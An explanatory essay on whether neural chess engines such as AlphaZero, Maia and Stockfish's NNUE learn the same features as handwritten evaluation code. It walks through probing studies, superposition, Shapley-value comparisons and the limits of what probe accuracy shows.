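# Whether neural networks learn the features that symbolic programs use, and what follows for interpretability

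## Features in a chess program and in a neural network

In a symbolic program, people write and name the variables and rules. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Its builders choose its size and training task, but not what any particular weight will stand for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out after training.

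A basic question in interpretability is whether a trained network learns the same features, or intermediate quantities, that a programmer would write for the task. If it does, researchers can interpret the network using concepts they already have. Chess suits the question because both symbolic programs and neural networks play it well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, every strong chess program until 2017 relied on hand-made chess rules and a search through possible moves. Then a network that had learned only from its own games beat the best of these programs.

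### How a handwritten evaluation scores a position

In one position late in a game, White has a king on g1, a queen on h5, a rook on e1, a knight on g5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d7, rooks on a8 and f8, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is Black's turn. White threatens to take the h7 pawn with the queen, which would be checkmate because the knight protects the queen there. Black can stop this by pushing the pawn to h6.

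Beginners learn to count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. By that count Black leads, 22 to 20. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that nobody knew a simple and exact formula for the worth of a position, but he thought an approximate one could be built from the pieces, the pawn formation, mobility and so on (quoted in *Chess*, a set of university course notes by Cafiero, 2026).

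Stockfish, an open-source chess program, long worked this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the evaluation in its version 8. The program turns a position *s* into a list of feature values φ(*s*), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

v(s, w) = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + …

People wrote the chess program's features and tuned their weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic methods. The program calculates most terms separately for White and Black, then subtracts one from the other. It also keeps separate middle-game and endgame values, which it blends according to how much material is left.

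The table applies six of the terms to the example. The details come from the source code of Stockfish 12, which Debian, a free operating system, distributes. Version 8 has terms with the same names but different constants.

| Term | What the code counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The value of the pieces on the board | Black is ahead |
| Mobility | Squares that each piece attacks, minus those that enemy pawns guard and a few others | The knight attacks six squares and five count, because a black pawn guards e6 |
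| King safety | Attacks near the king, possible checks, pawn shelter | White's queen and knight both attack squares beside Black's king |
| Threats | Attacks on pieces and pawns without strong protection | White's knight attacks the pawns on f7 and h7 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop | None on either side |
| Space | Safe squares in a side's own half of the centre | Zero, because the code skips this term once enough pieces have gone |

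The king-safety term is the most complicated of these. For Black's king, the code multiplies the number of white pieces attacking the surrounding zone (two) by the sum of their weights (81 for a knight, 10 for a queen), which gives 182. It adds 69 for every attack on a square next to the king, or 276 in total, because the knight and the queen each attack f7 and h7. It adds 185 because only the king defends h7, and another 772 because the queen can give check there without the king being able to take it. These add up to 1,415, before smaller adjustments for mobility, defenders and shelter. The code then squares the adjusted total and divides by 4,096 to get the middle-game penalty, so the penalty grows faster than the total.

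None of this shows that White threatens mate. As Silver and colleagues explain, the program relies on the sum only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks are pending. It searches through moves and replies, plays out the captures, and evaluates the position at the end of each line.

### How a network scores the same position

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, replaces the handwritten sum with a network. The network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. One grid has a 1 on g5 for White's knight and zeros elsewhere, and other grids do the same for the other kinds of piece. Further grids encode the seven preceding positions, castling rights, repetitions and move counts, but none marks threats or king safety.

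The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers before it and replaces negative results with zero, producing the layer's activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with 20 such layers, counting each block of operations as one layer. Each layer has 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. A single operation combines only a square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop's long diagonal needs several steps to cross the board.

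The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, an estimate of the game's result from −1 (a loss for the side to move) to +1 (a win).

Training starts from random weights. The system plays against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search: 800 simulated continuations that favour moves with a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits. The search yields improved move probabilities π, and the finished game yields a result *z*. The training process then changes the weights θ to reduce

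l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term penalises move probabilities *p* that differ from those of the search, and the last penalises large weights. After 44 million games of self-play, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

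McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it makes a cleaner test than most networks. People label the photographs used to train image classifiers and write the text used to train language models. A classifier trained to sort pictures into dogs and cats may have learned the concept "dog" from its labels. AlphaZero never saw a human game, and its training objective doesn't reward playing or thinking like a person. Any human concept inside it must therefore have another source, most plausibly chess itself. The test is still imperfect, because the designers supplied the rules and a grid-shaped input that separates the pieces by type.

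### What counts as a feature in a network

A feature in Stockfish is a named variable, and anyone can look up the code that computes it. A neural network has no named features to look up. Sometimes one neuron (the unit that produces one activation) follows a recognisable pattern, but often the pattern is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and look for directions in that space that match features. A direction is a list of numbers, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a single value. If that value rises and falls with the number of attacks on Black's king, the direction is a candidate for a king-attack feature.

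A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five features in a layer of two neurons. Each feature is represented by an arrow, and the five arrows start from one point, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its arrow is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring arrows are about 0.31, and the other two are negative. A threshold can remove these false readings. When two neighbouring features are active together, each reads about 1.31 instead of 1. The scheme works well if few features are active at once, but it makes each neuron respond to several unrelated things.

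A team at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, sometimes with the features arranged in a pentagon. In their paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they wrote that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of this in ordinary networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent work on meaningful features that have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

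Researchers usually look for a known concept with a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. A researcher collects many positions, has a program compute the concept for each (say, whether White can capture the queen), and records the activations. The probe learns a direction that fits some of the positions, and the researcher checks its predictions on the rest. Probes are usually kept simple because a powerful one might work out the concept itself from the raw piece locations, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

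A probe finds a correlation. To test whether the network depends on the information the probe detects, researchers intervene by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing the output. They could change the board instead, but it is hard to change one concept there without changing another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attacker, where moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing activations avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination of activations that no real position would cause, and later layers may then compute nonsense.

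### Three things called king safety

"King safety" can mean a concept that chess players have, a piece of code, or something a network computes. The players' concept has no exact definition, though strong players usually agree on whether a king is exposed.

A chess program's code defines king safety exactly, but programmers keep changing the definition. In May 2018, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180513-0520*, a Stockfish developer began counting pawn attacks on a wider zone around the king and lowered the weights of other attackers to compensate. Players' idea of king safety did not change with the code. Programmers also choose different penalties. *King Safety*, a page on a chess-programming wiki, prints one penalty table that stops rising at 650 hundredths of a pawn and another, from a Stockfish formula, that stops at 500.

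A neural network may compute a chess concept differently from a program's handwritten code. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, concluded that the network that later replaced Stockfish's handwritten evaluation seemed to evaluate attacks on the king well, but by a different method. So a probe that fails to recover Stockfish's king-safety score does not show that a network does not account for king safety. McGrath and colleagues, who used Stockfish 8's terms as their standard, call that choice arbitrary for much the same reason.

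### Four claims about "the same feature"

The statement that a network has the same feature as a program can mean at least four things. For king danger they are:

- Readable: a probe can predict king danger from the activations, in positions that played no part in fitting the probe.
- Used: changing the activations that carry king danger changes the network's move or value in the way one would expect.
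- Same procedure: the network builds king danger out of similar parts and does similar things with it, such as subtracting it from the score.
- Shared: other networks, with other random starting weights or other designs, arrive at it too.

Each claim, if true, would let a researcher do something different. A feature that can be read from the network is enough to flag positions in which the king is in danger. Editing that feature changes the network's play only if the network uses it. If the network and the program share a procedure, the program's code would help predict what the network does in unfamiliar positions. If different networks share a feature, work on one network would carry over to the next.

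A toy network shows how readability can hold alone. Suppose its only task is to report the material balance, and its last hidden layer has two activations. The activation *a* equals White's points minus Black's, and *b* happens to equal the number of white attacks on squares next to Black's king. The output is

output = 1·a + 0·b

In the example position, *a* is −2 and *b* is 4, so the output is −2, which is correct. A probe that reads *b* recovers the exact attack count in every position. But if a researcher sets *b* to zero, the output is still −2, so the network does not use the count. It has no king-safety step to compare with Stockfish's. After a second training run, *b* might instead track the number of pieces on dark squares. The two networks would still give identical answers, because *b* has no effect on the output.

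Real networks produce milder versions of this. McGrath and colleagues could read each side's simple piece count from AlphaZero's layers at every stage of training, and also from the raw input, so a successful probe for piece count is no evidence of what the network learned. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. If white knights stood on g5 mostly during attacks on the king, a probe for "attack" could succeed by detecting a knight on g5.

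Now let the output be *a* + *b*/2. The example's score rises from −2 to 0, and setting *b* to zero brings it back to −2, so the network uses the attack count. But it still doesn't follow Stockfish's procedure, because each extra attack always adds half a point, while Stockfish multiplies attackers by their weights, adds the undefended squares and safe checks, and then squares the total.

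## Which chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues chose 209 chess concepts and trained a separate probe for each one at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers. They repeated this with versions of the network from many stages of its training. The resulting charts show which concepts a probe can read, in which layers, and from what stage of training onwards.

### The concepts and the positions

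The team defines a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "the side to move has both its bishops" returns 1 or 0, a count of passed pawns returns a whole number, and Stockfish's king-safety score can take a wide range of values.

Of the concepts, 93 come from Stockfish 8. They are the terms of its handwritten evaluation and their total, in versions for each side and for the different phases of the game. The team wrote the other 116, which are narrower. They include whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, whether a side can capture the enemy queen, and how many isolated pawns a side has. A few stretch the definition because they record whether the next move in the game was a capture on a particular square, which depends on the player as well as the position.

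The positions came from 100,000 archived human games. For numerical concepts, the team used 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that guessing would be right half the time. Since the positions are the same for every version of the network, a change in a probe's score must come from a change in the network.

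### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a numerical concept, the fitting process looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

Here *zₙ* is the list of 16,384 activations for position *n*, and *cₙ* is the concept's value there. The squared part penalises wrong predictions. The term λ‖w‖₁ penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The trained probe is therefore sparse, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 adjustable weights could fit chance patterns in its training positions. Probes for yes-or-no concepts work the same way, except that they first convert the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

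The score for a numerical concept is r², which compares the probe's errors on the test positions with the errors of always guessing the average:

r² = 1 − Σ (cₘ − gₘ)² / Σ (cₘ − c̄)²

In this formula, *gₘ* is the probe's prediction for test position *m* and *c̄* is the average value of the concept. The following example uses four invented positions with an average score of 1.

| Position | Stockfish's score | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
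|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | 10 |

The probe's r² is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. A probe that predicted 1 every time would have an r² of 0, and a perfect one would have an r² of 1. Large misses lower r² sharply. If the prediction for position C were 1 instead of −1, the squared errors would sum to 5.5 and r² would fall to 0.45.

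For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which makes 85% accuracy a score of 0.7.

McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw input to identify concepts, such as piece counts, that are easy to read from the board itself. They also trained probes to predict random numbers from the activations, and those probes scored zero everywhere. The version they published in 2022 adds a comparison with the untrained network. An untrained network already spreads 7,616 input numbers over 16,384 activations, which alone could make some concepts easier to predict.

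Each layer is computed from the input, so no layer can add information about the position. But that information may be in a form that a probe can't read. When a probe's score rises from one layer to the next, the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can detect.

### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score was more readable than the team expected. After 64,000 of the million training steps, r² at the tenth layer was above 0.75 and stayed there, which means that the probe's typical error was less than half the usual spread of the scores. This is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because AlphaZero's network learns to estimate who will win, and Stockfish's total is also an estimate of who is ahead. Two good estimates of the same thing tend to agree even if they are computed in different ways.

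The narrower concepts are more telling, because AlphaZero is never trained to predict them. Probes could detect whether the side to move was in check and whether it could capture the enemy queen. Their scores rose over the first several layers, as information about distant pieces spread across the board. The score for whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately, if it were the opponent's turn, kept rising through the whole network, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign of at least one move of look-ahead.

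For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The later layers may be selecting a move, or computing things that aren't on the list of concepts.

Concepts began to matter to AlphaZero's evaluation in an order that resembles how people learn chess. The team fitted a weighted sum of six Stockfish terms to the network's value output at different stages of training. Material and space had a detectable weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps, and their weights didn't grow substantially until 32,000.

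Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw any of the other results. In his judgement, the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly in complicated positions, and the version from 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. He thought the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

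To check whether these results were an accident of one training run, the team repeated the probing on a network that had started from different random weights. The charts of which concepts could be read looked much the same, but the networks' choice of moves was less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies to White's third move, and many players today consider them equally good. One run gave one of these replies, a knight move, a probability of 93%, while another run gave it 5.5%.

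### Concepts that were hard to read

Some concepts never became readable, such as the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that their own method is the reason. A side can have eight pawns on many possible squares, so a probe needs many weights to track them, and the fitting process penalises each weight.

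A low score can mean that a concept is spread too widely for a sparse probe to recover. For example, the difference between the two sides' piece counts is a weighted sum of the input grids, so the input contains this information, but the sparse probes could not recover it until the network was trained.

Other concepts were readable for a few layers and then faded. In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked early and dropped sharply in later layers. (Imbalance rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops.) The drop needs explaining because each block of AlphaZero's network adds its results to the activations it receives, so a feature should persist unless later blocks overwrite or obscure it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use these quantities in a later step and then discard them, or may keep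 them in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. The first explanation fits imbalance only loosely, since imbalance also had almost no weight in predicting the network's value output.

Stockfish's threats term combines several kinds of threat, each with a weight chosen by Stockfish's programmers. Probes of AlphaZero predict this term less accurately than they predict particular threats, such as a possible queen capture. AlphaZero may therefore compute much the same threats but weight them differently.

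The team examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer. In 12 of these positions, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Often the two sides were halfway through an exchange of queens.

The likely cause is a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish plays out captures before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, and its network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. The team found these 12 positions in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined, not by looking for a striking example. However, the positions are among those with the most extreme errors, and most of the remaining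 errors have no such explanation.

### What a probe's score leaves open

No particular value of r² establishes that a concept is present. McGrath and colleagues trust sharp rises in r² between layers or training stages more than any single value. They acknowledge that their results are correlations and that a probe may have found something that merely occurs alongside the concept. Testing on new positions from the same kind of games doesn't rule this out.

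Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested how far probe scores can mislead. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the position from them. It did so almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must encode facts such as whether White has a queen. But as training went on, a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, became worse at detecting whether White has a queen. A probe made from a small neural network detected it much better. A concept can therefore become harder for a linear probe to read while the network still encodes it and uses it to rebuild the board.

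The same researchers also tested whether a concept that probes can read accurately is also important for play. They trained versions of the network that Stockfish now uses for evaluation, each time leaving out all positions that showed a certain concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. Leaving out positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the network's rating by 21.7 Elo points. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.) Leaving out positions where only one side had a pair of knights lowered it by only 10 points, although probes read both concepts from the normal network with nearly the same accuracy.

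Across the six concepts in this experiment, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss of playing strength was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when Pálsson and Björnsson instead compared the loss of strength with the drop in the probe's accuracy after retraining without the concept. Six concepts are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the results for bishops and knights show that a concept with a higher probe score is not necessarily more important.

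### Do deep layers become "alien"?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues later interpreted the fading of concepts in deep layers as a sign that strong networks stop thinking like people (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They probed a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching. It is an 18-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. Its input is the position as a line of text, followed by a possible move.

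The researchers tested six strategic concepts, including knight outposts, control of the centre and open files. The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate such themes. One kind of probe adapts a method that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* to look for concepts that human players do not yet have. In layers 2 and 5, this probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, its accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On the scale that McGrath and colleagues used, that is a fall from about 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3.

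Lomasov and colleagues then turned to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by strong players. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. The paper's abstract gives the general fall as 10 to 20%, but its detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deep layers develop "alien" representations.

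The measured decline with depth is real, but "alien" is a doubtful description of it. A similar fading would occur inside Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, which computes a king-safety penalty and adds it to the other terms. King safety can't be recovered from the total, even though people wrote every step. A network's last layers have to produce a move or a value, so they may drop a quantity that earlier layers have already used.

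AlphaZero's results are also evidence against a general drift away from human concepts in deeper layers. Threats, material and imbalance became less readable with depth, but most concepts levelled off, and the threat of checkmate became more readable. In the board game Hex, Lovering, Forde and colleagues found that probes read short-term endgame concepts best in the final layers of an AlphaZero-style network, and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Where a concept is readable seems to depend on the concept and on when the network needs it.

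The probes that Lomasov and colleagues used may have missed some concepts. Two of the three kinds are linear, and the compression experiment showed that a linear probe can fail on information that is still present. The third kind, a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole position, might have resolved this doubt, but its accuracy on standard chess was only 57 to 67%, well below that of the simpler probes. Because it misses concepts that the simpler probes can find, its failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

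The high accuracy in early layers may also be partly misleading. The two linear probes use only the activations at the point in the text where the network's chosen move appears. In a position that illustrates the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn, the best move is probably often such an advance, so an early-layer probe could do well by recognising the move without any concept of pawn advances. Probes on the raw input or on an untrained network would show how much this matters, but the study does not report any.

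The labels are also a weakness. McGrath and colleagues used code to label at least 50,000 training positions per concept. A collection of themed examples is much smaller, and a position that illustrates a knight outpost may well have an open file too. If such positions were labeled as having no open file, some of the probe's apparent errors were correct.

The network plays worse in Chess960, falling from grandmaster level to closer to amateur level, so its skill clearly depends on familiar positions. The drop in probe accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probes were also trained on standard positions and may have learned patterns that merely accompany a concept in ordinary games. Such probes would fail in Chess960 whether or not the network still represents the concept. Training new probes on Chess960 alone would separate the two explanations. Lomasov and colleagues tried this and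 got 66 to 76% accuracy with their best method, but they had only 240 positions for probes with 1,024 weights. Even if all 240 were used for testing, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the smallest drop could be due to chance.

Their results suggest that the last layers may be a bad place to read a network's concepts when monitoring it, and that a probe that works on familiar positions may fail on unfamiliar ones.

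### Networks that imitate human players

AlphaZero and the transformer were built to play well, whereas the Maia networks predict what a human player would do, including mistakes. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that receives the players' ratings along with the position, so one network can imitate a beginner or an expert. Finding human concepts in Maia-2 is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero, because Maia-2 learns from human games and is also trained to predict the legal moves, any piece the player captures and whether the move gives check.

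Studies of these networks so far differ on whether weaker play goes with less readable concepts. Tang and colleagues found that the readability of some concepts, such as the overall evaluation of the position, changed with the rating, while the readability of concepts that should not depend on skill stayed the same. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts became more readable as the imitated skill rose. It also reports that simple concepts were most readable in early layers and complex ones in later layers, much as in AlphaZero.

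Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that the accuracy of probes for chess concepts in Maia-2 changed almost not at all with the network's skill setting. They used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. For 172 concepts computed from the board with code, probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

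The choice of concepts probably explains part of the disagreement. The 172 concepts describe the current position, such as a threat to a piece, and a beginner's board has the same threats as an expert's. An overall evaluation also involves judgement, and beginners and experts differ in their judgement. Jiao and colleagues leave open whether concepts that involve planning several moves ahead would behave the same way.

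Their results also show that a readable concept may have little effect on a network's play. With the rating set below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions, although probes could read the relevant threats about as well as at expert settings. The team then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, and the figure rose to 82.8%. At low settings, then, the network had the information needed for better moves but made little use of it.

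The rating can also change which layers of a network matter for a move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied the successor network, Maia-3, without probes. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads, which move information between squares, one at a time and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, the average depth of the heads that mattered for a knight fork of king and queen increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. A map of what each layer does at one rating may therefore be wrong at another.

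## Stockfish's handwritten evaluation and the network that replaced it

AlphaZero and Stockfish differ in both search and evaluation, so it is hard to say why their scores diverge. Stockfish alone allows a cleaner comparison, because from August 2020 to July 2023 it contained both its handwritten evaluation and a small neural network for evaluating positions, and the same search could use either.

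### A network built for speed

The network is an NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented the design for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and volunteers adapted it to Stockfish.

Each input represents a king on one square and a piece on another. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network in Stockfish 14 has 45,056 inputs for each side (64 squares for that side's king × 11 kinds of piece × 64 squares for the piece). In the example position from the first section, one of White's inputs is 1 because White's king is on g1 and Black's queen is on d7. The board holds 14 pieces and pawns, so 14 of White's inputs are 1 and the rest are 0.

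The first layer adds up the weights of the active inputs. If Black pushes the h7 pawn to h6, one of White's inputs changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts the first input's weights from the sum and adds the second's, which is much faster than recomputing the whole sum. The result then goes through one of eight small sub-networks, depending on how many pieces remain.

Although no input to the network records whether a king is in danger, the designers defined every input in terms of a king's position, which probably makes attacks on a king easier to learn.

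The developers trained the network on scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The network therefore learns to estimate in one step the score that such a search would give.

### The gain in strength and the end of the handwritten evaluation

In a test of 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 games against Stockfish with the handwritten evaluation and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points. A second test, with more time and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89 points, and the developers announced a gain of more than 80. The network won although it is slower to compute. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* estimates that the engine typically searches about half as many positions per second with the network.

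For a while, the developers kept the handwritten evaluation for positions where it still helped. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, proposed using the network only when material was fairly balanced, because the handwritten code was faster in lopsided positions. Endgames with a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board were another exception. That side can't force a win if the bishop can't attack the corner where the pawn would promote and the enemy king reaches it. Most club players know this rule, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. According to Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*, the network could not recognise such draws, so Stockfish went back to the handwritten evaluation for these endgames.

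By 2023 the old code was used only in positions that were nearly decided. The developers then deleted it, for reasons given in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. It made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and it had not led to new inputs for the network, as had been hoped. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. Stockfish's documentation dates the removal to August 2023, but *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (Buchwald, 2023) shows that cleanup after the removal was already under way on 13 July. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1, the first version without the handwritten evaluation, describe a second, smaller network that took over the easily decided positions.

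According to the same documentation, the handwritten evaluation was about 250 Elo points behind the network by the end, a gap at which the stronger engine would score about 81% against the weaker one. This overstates how much playing strength is lost by writing features by hand, because the developers stopped improving the handwritten code in 2020 but kept improving the network. The gap of about 90 points in 2020 is a fairer measure, since the handwritten evaluation had been tuned for years until then.

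### How far the old terms explain the network's scores

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluations in Stockfish 14.1. They took 100,000 positions from a collection generated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and scored each position with both evaluations, without any search. They also recorded the values *c* of the 13 terms in the handwritten evaluation. Then they looked for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the network's score:

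network's score ≈ b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₃c₁₃

If every weight is 1 and *b* is 0, the sum is exactly the handwritten score. Even the best weights explained less than half of the variance in the network's score. The network might still use the quantities that the terms measure, but multiply them together or count some of them only in certain positions, and a weighted sum would miss both.

Pálsson and Björnsson compared the importance of the terms by estimating their Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose that material alone explains 0.40 of the variance in a score, king safety alone explains 0.10, and the two together explain 0.45. Material adds 0.40 if it is counted first and 0.35 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. King safety adds 0.10 or 0.05, which averages to 0.075. The two values add up to 0.45,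 the variance the terms explain together. Thirteen terms can be counted in more than six billion orders, so the researchers averaged over a sample of orders.

| Term | Handwritten evaluation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

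("Winnable" reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops stand on different colours.)

The Shapley values of all 13 terms should add up to the r² of the full weighted sum. They do for the handwritten evaluation, at 1.00, but for the network they add up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the paper's other figure of less than half. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves at least a quarter of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

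Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material and more on dynamic features such as passed pawns. Material's weight falls partly because the terms fit the network less well overall. As a share of what the terms explain, material falls from 57% in the handwritten evaluation to 55% in the network. King safety falls much further, from 8.6% to 2.5%, and passed pawns rise from 4.5% to 7.3%.

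The network's total score depends less on material than the handwritten evaluation's did, so Stockfish changed what its published scores mean. A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn, and it now means a 50% chance of winning.

A Shapley value measures how much of the variation in score across these 100,000 positions is attributed to a term, not how much the term matters for good play. The threats term has a value of only 0.012 even in the handwritten evaluation, where it affects the score. A term that is small in most positions gets a low value even if it decides a few games.

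On simpler concepts, the network's evaluations are close to those in chess books. Pálsson and Björnsson found that it gives the pieces roughly their textbook values. Other things being equal, it also scores a position higher for a side that has both bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, or whose opponent has doubled pawns.

### Why this r² can't be set beside AlphaZero's

Probes predicted Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations with an r² above 0.75. These probes predict a human-made score from 16,384 activations and can ignore everything in the network that is irrelevant to that score. The regression on Stockfish's network instead predicts the network's output from 13 human-made terms, which must account for everything that affects that output. The AlphaZero result therefore does not show that AlphaZero's network is closer to the handwritten evaluation than Stockfish's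 own network is.

Suppose a network's score is *m* + *t*, where *m* is the material balance and *t* is the value of threats that no handwritten term measures. Suppose also that *m* and *t* are independent and have equal variance. If the network computes *m* in one of its layers, a probe can recover it from that layer with an r² of 1, but a regression that predicts the same network's score from *m* has an r² of only 0.5.

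The closer counterpart in the AlphaZero study is the weighted sum of six Stockfish terms that McGrath and colleagues fitted to the network's value output.

### Reading the terms from inside the network

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes for the terms, once on the network's input and once on the activations after its first hidden layer. They did not probe deeper layers because the eight sub-networks process positions differently after that point.

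The probe's accuracy was higher after the first layer than at the input for every concept, but the improvement varied greatly. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable" but hardly rose for space.

They connect this contrast with importance, since "winnable" has the second-highest Shapley value and space has one of the lowest. The result for "winnable" may have another explanation. The term reduces a lead, so its value depends on which side is leading, and a probe could predict it fairly well from that alone.

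Inferring a concept's importance from a probe's accuracy is risky in any case. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) concludes that the two are only moderately correlated, based on experiments that left concepts such as the pair of bishops out of the training data.

### The case of king safety

The king-safety term matches the network poorly on both tests. Its Shapley value for the network is less than a quarter of its value for the handwritten evaluation, and probes for it were generally inaccurate. The probes did somewhat better in positions with many pieces and late in the endgame. These numbers alone might suggest that the network's evaluation depends little on the king.

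Pálsson and Björnsson then picked out positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage, and examined them by hand. The network was generally better at judging attacks on the king. The handwritten evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately.

This may be because the handwritten code adds the same 772 points for a safe queen check whether the check is mate or the king can step aside. In the example position, White's check is mate, so the points are justified. People chose that number because it works well on average, but a network trained on the results of searches can learn to tell many of the harmless checks from the dangerous ones.

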